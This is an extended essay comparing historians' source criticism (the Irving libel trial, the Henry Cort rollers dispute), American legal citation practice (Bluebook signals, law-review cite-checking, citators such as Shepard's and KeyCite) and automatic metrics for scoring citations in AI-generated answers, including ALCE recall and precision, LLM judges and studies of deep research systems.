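David Irving had written more than 30 books, most about the Second World War, and leading publishers had released some of them to favourable reviews. In *Denying the Holocaust* (1993), the American historian Deborah Lipstadt described him as a Holocaust denier who distorted evidence and manipulated documents. She also wrote that deniers count on readers who lack access to the documents or won't make the effort to check them. Irving sued Lipstadt and her British publisher, Penguin. English law presumes that defamatory words are untrue, so the defendants had to prove that Lipstadt's were substantially true, as the judge explained in Gray (2000), *Irving v. Penguin Books Limited*.

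The defence hired several historians, including Richard Evans of Cambridge. His 740-page report, *David Irving, Hitler and Holocaust Denial*, traces Irving's footnotes back to their sources. Evans checked selected episodes rather than every note. The defence chose these episodes and concentrated on a "chain of documents" that Irving had cited since a BBC broadcast in 1977 as evidence that Hitler tried to protect the Jews. The documents included records of Hitler's trial in 1924 and of the attacks on Jews in November 1938, and an entry in the diary of Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. For each episode, Evans compared Irving's account with the document Irving cited and with the other evidence available to him. The wider comparison was necessary because an author can quote one document accurately and leave out another that contradicts it.

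One of the episodes was the expulsion of Jews from Berlin in 1941. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, noted after a telephone call on 30 November: "Transport of Jews from Berlin. No liquidation." In *Hitler's War* (1977), Irving turned this into an explicit order that Jews were not to be liquidated. The document is real and Irving had found it himself, but his use of it is a quotation error because the note concerned a single trainload of people.

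In writing about the bombing of Dresden, Irving used a document of doubtful authenticity, Tagesbefehl 47. It was supposedly an official order of the day, according to which the dead might eventually number 250,000. Irving had called it "spurious" in 1963. After he obtained a copy the next year, the Dresden archivist warned him that it was an obvious forgery, but he told his German publisher and the Provost of Coventry Cathedral that he had no doubt it was genuine. The man who had supplied the copy then told Irving that he couldn't vouch for it. Irving still printed it in an appendix to a 1966 edition without warning readers.

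Official reports that surfaced later put the number of dead at about 25,000. Irving wrote to *The Times* to publicise the new figure, and Gray gave him credit for that. But in the 1990s Irving was still claiming 100,000 or more. His supporting estimates came second-hand, from an uncorroborated source, or from letters whose writers he did not identify. Gray concluded that no responsible historian would have made such claims.

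Evans told the court that anyone can misread a document, but he argued that Irving's supposed mistakes were deliberate because they all excused Hitler. If honest mistakes were as likely to harm Hitler's reputation as to help it, the chance of ten mistakes all helping it would be 1 in 1,024. That calculation needs caution because the defence had chosen the episodes, and anyone who checks only passages favourable to Hitler will find errors favourable to Hitler. The Dresden case is stronger evidence of intent, because people had warned Irving about the document before he printed it. An audit of AI writing could also record which side each error favours, and could avoid the selection problem by checking citations chosen at random.

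Irving replied that he had never knowingly misquoted or suppressed a document. He pointed to passages in his books that were critical of Hitler, and to his habit of making newly discovered papers public, which he said no dishonest historian would do. Evans acknowledged that Irving had uncovered much new material. Making documents available shows some openness, but it protects only readers who compare them with the books.

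On 11 April 2000, Gray found for the defendants. The New Statesman reported his finding that in most of the instances cited Irving had "significantly misrepresented what the evidence, objectively examined, reveals". JTA's *Holocaust denier exposed as 'marginal crank'* quotes his finding that the falsification was deliberate "for the most part". Gray rejected some of the criticisms, accepting Irving's reason for choosing the higher of two casualty estimates by the same man and rejecting Lipstadt's account of how Irving had treated glass plates from a Moscow archive. The Court of Appeal refused Irving permission to appeal in July 2001, according to the Irving Trial Archive's *Irving v Penguin Books & Lipstadt*.

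Gray assessed how Irving had treated the evidence, which a court could do by comparing Irving's books with documents. He insisted that it was not his task to decide what had happened under the Nazis. An auditor of AI writing can similarly find that an answer misrepresents its sources without settling the underlying question. But nobody could check a chatbot's daily output the way the experts and the court checked Irving's work. The experts' reports came to more than 2,000 pages, the court heard 32 days of evidence, and The Independent's *Racist. Anti-Semite. Holocaust denier. How history will judge David Irving* put the defence costs at £2 million.

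### The dispute over Henry Cort's rollers

A more recent audit left scholars divided. In *Black metallurgists and the making of the industrial revolution* (2023), Jenny Bulstrode argued that 76 Black metalworkers in Jamaica had developed a process that the English ironmaster Henry Cort took credit for. Cort's 1783 patent covered a way of turning scrap iron into bars by passing it through grooved rollers. *History's Replication Crisis* (Hansen, 2023) lists coverage of her claim by NPR, the *Guardian*, The World and *New Scientist*. An AI system could have cited all four that summer, and a reader might have taken them for independent sources, but they all relied on Bulstrode's article.

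Oliver Jelf looked up the documents that Bulstrode cited and printed transcriptions of them. Jelf, in *The origin of Henry Cort's iron-rolling process* (2025), makes three main objections:

- Bulstrode stated that the Jamaican foundry had grooved rollers and cited a petition by the owner's daughter. There are no rollers in the petition.
- She wrote that a relative of Cort's, John Cort, had brought news of the foundry to Portsmouth when his damaged ship, the *Abby*, had to put in there. The quoted description of the damage concerns a warship, the *Princess Royal*. A newspaper notice that Bulstrode cited for the *Abby*'s cargo records its arrival at Lancaster.
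- A letter of 1788 describes how "such of the Stock as might be of use to the Enemy" went aboard naval ships when the governor had the foundry destroyed. Bulstrode replaced the opening words with "anything", which makes it easier to believe that machinery went too.

The editors of the journal, *History and Technology*, corrected the error about the ship but stood by the article. They accepted that none of the sources refers directly to grooved rollers for iron at the foundry. They argued that the inference was sound because the workers made grooved rollers for crushing sugar cane, knew how to work scrap iron and supplied the navy, which also linked Jamaica with Portsmouth. They added that slaveholders and officials had created the surviving archives, so historians should not expect to find the workers' inventions recorded there. In its *BSHS Council statement on Black metallurgists*, the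 British Society for the History of Science also backed Bulstrode and condemned the personal abuse she had received.

Jelf's comparison settles what is in the documents, and the editors agree with him about the ship and the missing rollers. The remaining disagreement is over how much a historian may infer when the people concerned left few records. The editors give good reasons to think that the workers could have developed such a process, but those reasons fall well short of showing that they did, or that Cort learned of it. Bulstrode's text makes this harder to see by presenting the rollers as a fact with a reference. If she had marked them as an inference, as an epigrapher brackets a restored word, readers would have known what kind of argument she was making.

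Peer review had not caught the problem about the ship. Hansen, who has refereed many papers by historians, explains that a referee can't travel to an archive to check every new source and has to trust the author. He supports the historian Anton Howes's proposal that authors share copies of their sources where possible. This is easier for AI systems that write from supplied documents, since the documents are already digital.

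### Which judgements can become data

Source criticism depends on skill and context, and historians have never agreed on a full set of rules for it, which is a serious objection to using it as a model. Gray made a similar point about Dresden, that historical evidence does not divide neatly into reliable and unreliable, and that judging how much weight an item deserves is part of a historian's skill. That weight also depends on the question being asked. The forged order is worthless as evidence of how many people died at Dresden, but a historian of propaganda might find it very useful.

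Even a plain text can require a lot of background knowledge to interpret. The governor of Jamaica wrote in 1782 that an army in the mountains would be "formidable". Jelf reads this as part of a plan to resist a French and Spanish invasion, the subject of the surrounding pages. The journal's editors read it in light of earlier wars against the Maroons, communities of people who had escaped slavery and held the mountains against the British. A checklist would not settle which reading is right, and a model that filled one in might only make its answer look like the result of judgement.

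The reply is that some of the information behind a historian's judgement can be recorded even if the judgement cannot. The date of a source, how its author knew the facts, and which other source it depends on would all fit into a database. Returning to the deaths in Aldmere, a system might keep these records:

| Source | Date | How the author knew | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Aldmere Courier* | October 1849 | Heard the number from a town official | Unnamed official |
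| Reed's *History of Aldmere* | 1902 | Read it in the newspaper | *Aldmere Courier* |
| Local history website | 2019 | Read it in Reed's book | Reed |
| Parish burial register | 1849 | The clergyman conducted the burials | No other source |

A program can follow the last column and find that the first three sources have a single origin. An answer that cited all four would have at most two independent sources. It might have only one, because nothing in the newspaper rules out that the official counted the entries in the register. Another field could hold the correction that the newspaper printed a week later.

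Someone still has to fill in the fields, and many entries would have to read "unknown", because web pages often show the date of their last update rather than the date of writing, and few writers admit to rewording a press release. Tendency is even harder to handle, because a field can record that the physician was campaigning for a new water supply, but a historian has to decide how much that should lower confidence in his count.

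## The case for legal citation as a model

A historian's footnote names a source but usually leaves the reader to work out how it bears on the sentence. American lawyers state this relationship in the citation, with a small set of standard words called signals. They also give the page of the relevant passage, and before relying on a court's decision they look up how later courts have treated it. An AI system could store each of these details as a field in a database.

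Most American lawyers follow *The Bluebook*, a citation manual that student editors at four law reviews revise every five years. A typical citation is *Estelle v. Gamble*, 429 U.S. 97, 104 (1976). The decision begins on page 97 of volume 429 of the *United States Reports*, the Supreme Court's official series. The second page number, 104, is called a pinpoint and gives the page of the passage the writer relies on.

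### Signals, pinpoints and parentheticals

*Bluebook Signals Explained* (Miller, 2026), a handout from Georgetown Law's writing centre, illustrates every signal with examples about prisoners' medical care. In *Estelle*, the Supreme Court held that prison officials violate the ban on cruel and unusual punishment if they are deliberately indifferent to a prisoner's serious medical needs.

| Signal | Relation of source to claim | Claim | Source |
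|---|---|---|---|
| None | The claim appears in the source, in the same words or others. | Prison officers may not be deliberately indifferent to a prisoner's serious medical needs. | *Estelle*, where the Court held this |
| *See* | The source clearly supports the claim, but the reader has to take a small step of inference. | It is important to give prisoners proper medical care. | *Estelle*, where the Court did not discuss importance but ruled that such neglect is unconstitutional |
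| *See also* | The source adds support that is less direct or carries less authority. | The ban protects prisoners' dignity as well as their physical safety. | An article on how the Court came to recognise dignity |
| *Cf.* | The source supports a different claim that is similar enough to help. | A broken leg is a serious medical need. | A decision that a broken arm is one |
| *But see* | The source clearly but indirectly supports the opposite claim. | *Estelle* gives prisoners meaningful protection. | An article whose author argues that it does little in practice |
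| *Contra* | The opposite claim appears in the source. | Only physical injuries and illnesses can be serious medical needs. | A decision that psychological needs can be too |

A lawyer who cites a source with no signal is making the strongest assertion, that the source states the claim directly. Rashkin and colleagues' sum of three film running times would need the signal *see*, because the total appears nowhere in the source. Most advice about a particular person would need it too. Miller uses *see* for a sentence about a client's right to treatment, because *Estelle* was not about that client. A chatbot that tells a tenant what her landlord owes her would likewise be applying a source that is not about her.

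Other signals show that a source is one example of many (*e.g.*), that a second source agrees with the one in the text (*accord*), or that a source is only background (*see generally*). The signals for contradiction are rare, but they show that a source disagrees with the writer, which a plain list of links cannot do. The system depends on writers choosing signals carefully. Tarlton Law Library's *Bluebook Legal Citation* describes *see* as probably the most used and most abused signal, because writers treat it as a catch-all. A model that had to label its own citations might well misuse *see* in the same way.

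Every signal except *see generally* requires a pinpoint. The weaker signals also need a parenthetical, a short explanation in brackets after the citation. For the broken leg, it is "(holding that a broken arm qualifies as a serious medical need)". This divides the analogy into two parts. Anyone can confirm on the cited page what the court held about an arm, and the reader can then judge whether a leg is similar enough. Lawyers also use parentheticals to summarise a court's reasoning, the facts of a case or the way a court treated an earlier decision, according to Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*

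### How law reviews check footnotes

Law reviews, the journals that publish most American legal scholarship, have student staff who check an author's signals and sources before publication. The Robert Crown Law Library at Stanford defines cite-checking as confirming that the cited source supports the author's claim. Dickerson (2000), in *Citation Frustrations*, drew on the manuals of several law reviews to write model guidelines. In outline, the student should:

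1. Read the article through without editing it, and note any sources that may be hard to find.
2. Get hold of every source, on paper if possible. Skipping one "simply is not acceptable".
3. Find each cited passage and read enough around it to judge whether the author has used it properly.
4. Compare the passage with the author's sentence, and ask whether it gives as much support as the signal implies.
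5. Check quotations word for word, and look for paraphrases that are really quotations. If the cited passage is itself a quotation, name the original source.
6. Correct wrong pinpoints and supply missing ones.
7. Mark any statement that needs a footnote and has none.
8. Look up every case and statute in a citator, an index of how later courts have treated it, and attach the printout.
9. File copies of the cited pages by footnote number, with the relevant lines highlighted, and send the editor a memo listing missing sources and unresolved doubts.

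The editor then checks one source in every ten footnotes, or one in every five if problems turn up. The procedure covers missing references as well as faulty ones, and it leaves evidence of the checking. If the file has no copy of a source, the editor presumes that the student never looked at that source. An AI checker could follow the same rule, and a verdict of "supported" would count only if software had saved the passage it was based on.

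### How a sound citation becomes wrong

Courts in common-law countries follow earlier decisions in similar cases, but a court with enough authority can overrule a decision. A citation to that decision can then become wrong even though the cited page has not changed. For forty years, American lawyers cited *Chevron* (1984) for the rule that courts should accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled it in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in 2024 (Vaquill, *Is CourtListener Reliable?*). Much of the text about *Chevron* in a language model's training data probably predates that ruling.

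The two best-known citators are Shepard's, which belongs to LexisNexis, and KeyCite, which belongs to Thomson Reuters. Legal editors at these companies examine how new decisions treat the older ones they cite. At Shepard's they choose from a list of phrases, each with its own colour. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal Indicators and Analysis Phrases* defines the common ones, including these:

| Phrase | What the later court did | Colour |
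|---|---|---|
| Overruled by | Expressly rejected all or part of the decision | Red |
| Abrogated by | Departed from the decision in effect, but not explicitly | Red |
| Questioned by | Doubted that the decision is still valid, because of something that has happened since | Orange |
| Criticized by | Disagreed with the reasoning or result, perhaps without the authority to change the decision's standing | Yellow |
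| Distinguished by | Found that the facts differed or that the law applied differently | Yellow |
| Explained by | Interpreted or clarified the decision | Blue |
| Followed by | Relied on the decision as authority | Green |

The colours save time but leave out information. A decision gets the same yellow mark whether a later court criticised it or only distinguished it, though distinguishing a decision may leave it as sound as before. A decision with a red flag may still be good law on some points. Thomson Reuters' *About KeyCite Status Flags* explains that the flag means a decision is no longer good law for at least one of its points.

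KeyCite also warns about decisions that no court has overruled by name. If the court in case B overrules case A, and case C had relied on A for the same point, KeyCite marks C with an "overruling risk" icon. A historian who discovered that a newspaper report was false would doubt Reed's *History of Aldmere* for the same reason.

Most decisions have not lost their authority. In LexisNexis' own comparison of Shepard's with a competitor, the two services marked 2.6 and 2.4 percent of cases as no longer good law. The other labels involve more judgement. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) used 239 pairs of cases from an earlier study of citators, after excluding pairs on which experts might reasonably disagree. Even so, 46 of the 239 had more than one acceptable label. The paper sorted the 16 labels into five broader groups, partly because the practical difference between "criticized"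 and "questioned" can be slight. A fixed vocabulary may help a little. *Yellow Flag Fever* (Kirschenfeld, 2016) found that a citator with a hierarchy of set descriptions appeared marginally more accurate.

The non-profit Free Law Project is building an open citator and has recruited legal experts to label cases for testing it. Gao (2025), in *Citator Expert Annotation Project*, reports that two experts read each case and a third decides when they differ. If the experts cannot reach a consensus, they use the label "Ambiguous". A separate label, "Unverifiable", is for predictions that the project's AI model cannot back with solid evidence.

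### A record for each claim

*Introductory Signals*, a blog post by Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly works, describes legal signals as a form of "citation typing", or labelling links by what they mean. Casetext's citator, SmartCite, has already used these signals as data. According to LawNext's *Casetext's New SmartCite Citator Is Its Answer to Shepard's and KeyCite* (2019), it gave yellow flags to cases that judges had cited with *but see*, *but cf.* or *contra*, and displayed the judges' own parentheticals as summaries.

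A fuller record would link each claim to a source, a location, a type of relation and a status on a given date. Suppose that someone asks an AI system about deposits in the invented state of Westmark, and it answers:

> A landlord "need give no written reason" for keeping a tenant's deposit. *Harlow v. Pine Street Apartments*, 212 Westm. 340, 346 (1998). A storage company that keeps a customer's deposit probably need not give one either. *Cf. id.* (holding that landlords need not give written reasons).

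*Id.* means the source just cited. *Harlow* exists in this example, and the quoted words are on page 346. But in 2023, in *Ortega v. Dunmore*, Westmark's highest court overruled *Harlow* on this point and held that landlords must give written reasons. The records would be:

| Field | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A landlord in Westmark need not give written reasons for keeping a deposit. | A storage company in Westmark probably need not give written reasons for keeping a deposit. |
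| Source | *Harlow v. Pine Street Apartments* (1998) | *Harlow v. Pine Street Apartments* (1998) |
| Location | 212 Westm. 340, at 346 | 212 Westm. 340, at 346 |
| Relation | Direct statement (no signal) | Analogy (*cf.*) |
| Status on 1 March 2020 | Good law | Good law |
| Status on 1 March 2026 | Overruled on this point by *Ortega* | Overruled on this point by *Ortega* |

The first citation would pass any check for support, but a landlord who relied on the answer in 2026 could lose in court because the rule has been overruled. Only the last row shows this. The overruling also leaves the second sentence with very little support, because that sentence relies on an analogy with the rule.

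The status has to belong to a point of law rather than to the whole case. Suppose that on page 351 of *Harlow* the court also gave tenants two years to sue, and *Ortega* did not change that rule. *Harlow* would have a red flag, but a citation to page 351 for the two-year limit would still be good. Without the pinpoint, a program could not easily tell that citation from one to the part of *Harlow* that is no longer good law.

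The wording of the claim also matters. *Harlow* is still a proper source for the statement that Westmark's highest court took the landlords' side in 1998. A program that rejected every overruled case would reject this valid citation too. Lawyers avoid confusion by adding the later history to the citation, here "*overruled by Ortega v. Dunmore*". Under Dickerson's guidelines, students should include it whenever they cite a case in full.

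In training, the relation field lets a grader give a finer score than "supported" or "unsupported". The grader could accept the sentence about storage companies with *cf.* and its explanation, but give it a lower score if the model had used no citation signal, because page 346 doesn't mention storage companies. The date also matters because a model rewarded in 2022 for stating the rule in *Harlow* would have learned something that became false a year later.

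Lawyers' citations are one-sided as training data, because lawyers mostly cite cases that help them. Demir and Canbaz built a test set called PARCEL to get examples of failure. They collected more than 700 parentheticals from 85 briefs filed in New York's highest court and kept 180 as patterns. A language model then wrote 849 supported claims about the court's recent decisions and produced false versions, for instance by changing "affirmed" to "reversed" or attributing the majority's view to a dissenting judge. It also wrote claims with plausible details that were not in the decision. The set has 3,396 claims, each labeled "supported", "refuted" or "not found".

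Verma made false examples from real citations by either substituting an unrelated case or changing only the page number cited. The language models tested detected nearly all the unrelated cases but missed many of the wrong pages.

### Criticisms and replies

All this takes a lot of work. Dickerson suggests allowing students one day for every ten footnotes. Building a citator takes far more. LawNext's *New Citators from vLex and Paxton* (2024) reports that extending a California citator to the rest of the United States took another two years and several million dollars after the company developing it merged with vLex. The expanded citator still relies partly on human editors.

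The law professor Daniel Solove thinks that pinpoints are often a waste of time, except for quotations and facts that are hard to find. He compares them to directions that specify the office, the desk and the third document in the pile. He was answering a former law-review editor, who had complained of authors who supplied no pinpoints and expected the staff to find their support. Solove's objection is weaker for an AI system that retrieves passages, because the system can record where each passage came from with almost no extra work, though checking the relation and the status still takes a lot of work.

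Another complaint is that legal citation puts form before substance. The first *Bluebook*, in 1926, had 26 pages, and the 2025 edition has 354. Richard Posner, a judge and the manual's best-known critic, argued that a citation should help readers decide whether a source is worth looking up and help them find it. He thought efforts at uniformity beyond the basic conventions bring rapidly diminishing returns. Craighead, who led the work on the 2025 edition, reviews these criticisms in *The Bluebook: An Insider's Perspective* and admits that the revision process is "shockingly arbitrary". For example, lawyers had begun writing "cleaned up" after quotations from which they had removed distracting brackets and punctuation. One of the four law reviews refused to adopt the phrase, partly because of a sour exchange with the man who coined it, so the manual now prescribes "citation modified".

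Craighead replies that unfamiliar sources need detailed rules, and that some rules are useful simply because everyone follows them. Book titles could be in small capitals and article titles in italics, or the other way round, but readers can use the formatting to tell books from articles only if writers agree on it. Craighead also cites Bret Asbury and Thomas Cole, who argue that learning to notice such details trains lawyers to make fine distinctions. That is a reason to teach the rules to students, but a program that formats references doesn't get the same benefit.

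The argument for agreement is stronger for signals. The 1996 edition dropped *contra*, a change Grantmore (2000) complained about in *The Death of Contra*. According to the State Bar of Arizona, the edition also blurred the distinction between direct and indirect support. The next edition restored that distinction, and *contra* has since returned, but readers still find unhelpful signals in articles and briefs from the late 1990s. Some lawyers who learned the rules then may still put *see* before every citation. In *Mixed Signals*, Willmann and Golson (2022) likewise blame the changing editions for differences between generations of lawyers. A database of citations would therefore need to record which version of the labels it used.

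Critics also object that students lack the expertise to judge scholarship. The Volokh Conspiracy's *At Least One Cheer for Law Reviews* accepts this objection to students choosing articles, but defends their work on footnotes. The law professor who wrote the post had checked a footnote in Nancy MacLean's *Democracy in Chains* for the statement that a former dean hired only white men. The professor reports that the cited source did not say this and named a colleague of Japanese descent, which any careful student could have found by checking it. Dickerson tells students not to assume that judges and professors make fewer mistakes than they do. Students are less able to judge an analogy, or whether two cases differ enough for a court to distinguish them, and the guidelines ask them to refer their doubts to an editor.

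A source can also support a sentence and still be wrong. The Volokh Conspiracy post concedes that a Holocaust denier who cited other deniers' books would pass a law review's check. It claims only that checking stops authors from inventing things, or being extremely careless, and then adding footnotes to look scholarly. Citators go further by flagging cases that have been overruled, but they work because courts have the authority to decide what the law is, and nobody has similar authority over history. Journals retract papers and newspapers print corrections, but many errors never receive either, so outside law an empty status field would mean only that nobody had recorded a problem.

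## The case for automatic attribution metrics

A legal signal or an editor's siglum records more about a citation than whether the source supports the claim. Most research on AI citations starts with support alone. It is what a reader most needs to know, and researchers can define it precisely enough for a program to test. Once a program can score support, developers can compare two systems on thousands of answers, keep the better one and try to improve it. None of this requires a model to know the difference between *see* and *cf.*

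### A standard for support

Rashkin and colleagues supplied the definition by building their "according to" test into a formal standard. They call a sentence "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) if it meets four conditions:

1. The system provides a source with the sentence.
2. A reader can tell what the sentence means in its context.
3. Rewritten to stand alone, the sentence makes a statement. A question does not count.
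4. The rewritten sentence passes the "according to" test.

The definition also specifies when the reader interprets the sentence, because its truth can depend on the time. For example, "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" became true only in late 2016.

To find out whether people could apply the standard, Rashkin and colleagues trained nine annotators and gave each example to five of them. The annotators first read the model's output without the source and said whether they understood all of it. Seeing the source at this stage might have helped them work out an unclear pronoun that would puzzle other readers. They then read the source and judged, yes or no, whether it supported everything in the output. A single altered detail or missing piece of context was enough for a no. Agreement was moderate to high, but the work required paid staff, several rounds of training and a growing list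 of difficult cases. Later researchers looked for a program that could judge whether the source supported the output.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built a benchmark called ALCE around such a program. It has 3,000 questions from three collections. For each question, a system has to find passages of 100 words in a fixed body of text, write an answer and cite up to three passages per sentence. An entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, then takes the annotators' place. It outputs 1 if the cited passages entail the sentence and 0 if they do not. Two scores come from these outputs:

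```
recall of a sentence   = 1 if its cited passages, read together, entail it
                         0 if they do not, or if it has no citation

precision of a citation = 0 if the sentence's recall is 0, or if
                            (a) the passage alone does not entail the sentence, and
                            (b) the sentence's other passages entail it without this one
                          1 otherwise
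```

Citation recall is the share of all sentences that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of all citations that contribute to that support.

Suppose a system gives a four-sentence answer to a question about the cholera outbreak in the invented town of Aldmere, using Reed's history, the census and the minutes of the board of health.

| Sentence | Passages cited | Recall | Precision |
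|---|---|---|---|
| Cholera killed 212 people in Aldmere in 1849. | Reed, census | 1 | Reed 1, census 0 |
| The sickness appeared first in Mill Street, which had 310 residents in 1851. | Reed, census | 1 | Reed 1, census 1 |
| The board of health closed the street's pump in September, and the deaths stopped within a week. | Minutes | 0 | Minutes 0 |
| Neighbouring towns had fewer deaths. | None | 0 | – |

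Reed gives the number of deaths, so the census adds nothing to the first sentence. For the second, Reed has the start of the outbreak and the census has the population of the street. Neither is enough alone, and removing either would leave part of the sentence without support, so both citations count. The minutes record the closing of the pump but do not mention when the deaths stopped. Researchers often combine the two scores in a single figure, F1, for which *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula used here:

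```
citation recall    = (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4             = 50%
citation precision = (1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5         = 60%
F1                 = 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6)     = 55%
```

The scores depend on how the system divides its claims into sentences. If it had put the closing of the pump and the end of the deaths in separate sentences, each citing the minutes, recall would be 60 percent and precision 67 percent, even though the claims and evidence would be the same.

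Gao and colleagues acknowledge that precision can also reject citations a reader might find useful. If one passage supports a whole sentence and a second supports half of it, the second counts as irrelevant. They were more concerned about cheating, because a system that copies the top search result and cites it gets almost perfect citation scores. ALCE therefore scores fluency and correctness too. Copying the whole passage does badly on fluency, and copying only its first two sentences does badly on correctness.

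### Language models as judges

Many newer benchmarks replace the entailment model with an LLM judge, a language model that follows written scoring instructions. These instructions can change what a score means. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), as in *DR Tulu*, the judge does not penalize uncited sentences that need no citation. It also counts a citation as precise if the passage supports some of the sentence's key points. Under that rule, the board's minutes would get 1 instead of 0, and precision for the Aldmere answer would rise from 60 to 80 percent. *RWGBench* (2026), which tests the related-work sections of scientific papers, gives 1 for entailment, 0 for contradiction and 0.5 for anything in between, so a passage unrelated to the claim could get 0.5.

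Schreieder and colleagues counted 300 metrics in their survey, but only two evaluation frameworks, one of them ALCE, that more than one study had used. Two papers can both report "citation precision" but measure different things. Researchers also disagree about whether a yes-or-no verdict is good enough. CiteEval, a 2025 benchmark, is based on the view that such a verdict is a poor proxy for citation quality, according to *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026). CiteEval scores each citation on a finer scale and against everything the system retrieved, so a weak source can lose marks when the system had found a better one.

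Scoring attribution no longer requires the largest models. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports that small entailment models match large judges at a fraction of the cost. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judges and found cheaper models competitive.

### What each design guarantees

Developers have used these scores to compare ways of building a system that cites. Schreieder and colleagues found 126 approaches that draw on evidence outside the model. In 58 percent, the system retrieves documents and then writes; in 20 percent, the user supplies the evidence; in 18 percent, the system writes first and looks for sources afterwards; and in 4 percent, it searches while writing.

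If a system retrieves documents before writing, and a program rejects any citation number that matches none of them, every cited document is guaranteed to have been in the model's input when it wrote. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds this check into the model, which cites as it writes. In a language model, a citation number normally carries no information about its document. *C2-Cite* represents each number by averaging the numerical representations of the words in its document. As the model writes, one component determines whether the next item is a word or a citation, and another selects the best-matching supplied document for each citation. The model cannot cite a document outside the set, but it can still pick the wrong one. On ALCE, a benchmark still in use three years after its release, the system beat the best earlier one by an average of 5.8 percent in citation F1 and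 17.4 percent in correctness.

If a model writes first and finds sources afterwards, the sources will exist but may not support what it wrote. Gao and colleagues compared retrieving sources before and after writing, using the 2023 version of ChatGPT on a set of ambiguous factual questions. When the model had five retrieved passages in its input, its citation recall was 74 percent. When it wrote from memory and a search program attached the closest passage to each sentence, recall fell to 27 percent, although the answers were nearly as accurate. Many sentences were true but resembled nothing in the collection, so the program had no good passage to attach.

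Deep research systems search repeatedly, so they can look for evidence on a specific point. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports this way. They checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Among the models from the leading companies, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of pages were on topic, but support ranged from 39 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Support got worse with more searching. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the support score fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and on-topic pages stayed above 92 percent throughout, so a reader who opened a few pages and glanced at the headings would not have noticed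 the problem.

Quotation gives the strongest guarantee, because a program can compare a quote with its source letter by letter. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer 222 questions from four medical guidelines and attach a short exact quote to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98.0 percent of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1 percent. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3 percent.

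Claude Opus 5 had a low figure because it quoted too little of the evidence, not because most of its claims were wrong. Its quotes nearly always supported part of the claim, and when Zhang and colleagues searched the guideline sections the model had read for further quotes, the share of claims with full support rose to 85.1 percent. A design that shows the reader the exact words may also be more useful than one that links to a whole page, even if it scores lower, because the reader can see at once what is missing.

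Hirsch and colleagues show how a metric can identify which part of a longer chain of components to fix, and how quotation can help fix it. They scored each component of three deep research systems against its own inputs. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that copied snippets from web pages made mistakes in 4 percent of the cases they sampled, compared with 71 percent for the one that wrote notes. They gave the snippets, instead of the notes, to the component that writes the final report, and separately told it to avoid uncited information. These changes raised citation recall by about five points without making the reports worse.

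### Metrics and scholarly practice compared

Automatic scoring works at a scale that no scholarly procedure can match. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) scored 761,495 citations from ten models that search the web. At Dickerson's rate of ten footnotes a day, one law student would need more than two hundred years to check them. A metric also covers every sentence in an answer, whereas a law-review editor rechecks one source in every ten footnotes.

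Both advantages have limits in practice. Seo and colleagues could download only 58 percent of the pages that the models had cited, and the failures were concentrated on forums, which block automatic visitors and are often poor sources. Another laboratory can repeat a test and compare scores when the document collection and search program are fixed, but on the live web a system may cite different pages each time someone asks the same question. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) points out that the standard metrics ignore this variation.

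| Feature | Scholarly practice | Citation recall and precision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount checked | A sample, or one body of work at great length | Every sentence whose sources the program can open |
| Repeatability | Careful readers often disagree | The same entailment model gives the same answer and documents the same score |
| Missing citations | Cite-checkers mark them | Lower the recall score |
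| Standing of the source | Historians examine its origin, and lawyers its authority | No effect |
| Independence | Historians trace each account to its origin | Two copies of one report count as two good citations |
| Contrary evidence | An apparatus prints rejected readings, and lawyers use *but see* | No effect if the answer leaves it out |
| Relation of source to claim | Signals and editorial brackets | Supported or not |
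| Later invalidation | Citators | No effect |

Neither score shows whether the model relied on the source, as *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) says of its own entailment scores.

### Adding the missing features

People who build metrics argue, with good reason, that the missing features in the lower half of this table can be scored too. Support was also a matter of judgement until someone defined it as a score, and the same can be done for independence or contrary evidence. By late 2026, researchers had at least proposed a measure for each of the missing features.

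The most ambitious attempt covers several at once. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, put a series of questions to an LLM judge about the main claim in an answer:

1. Does the claim cite a relevant document?
2. Do at least two of the cited documents support it?
3. Do these documents go back to at least two independent origins?
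4. If the retrieved documents conflict, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. Does the answer attribute the disagreement to the right sources or, if there is none, avoid claiming too much or too little?
6. Does the answer weigh the conflicting sources by authority, date and consistency?

Scoring stops at the first failure, so the score shows how far the answer got. Zhao and colleagues applied the procedure to 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant, Yuanbao, all of which had passed the company's correctness check. In 85 of them the supporting sources were not independent, and another 32 did not account for a conflict. Ordinary citation metrics would miss both faults. Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model to apply the questions efficiently enough to serve as a reward.

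The order of the questions also creates a problem. An answer fails at the second question if it cites only the statute that settles a legal point, or only a parish burial register, even though a lawyer or historian would often prefer it to an answer with two weaker sources.

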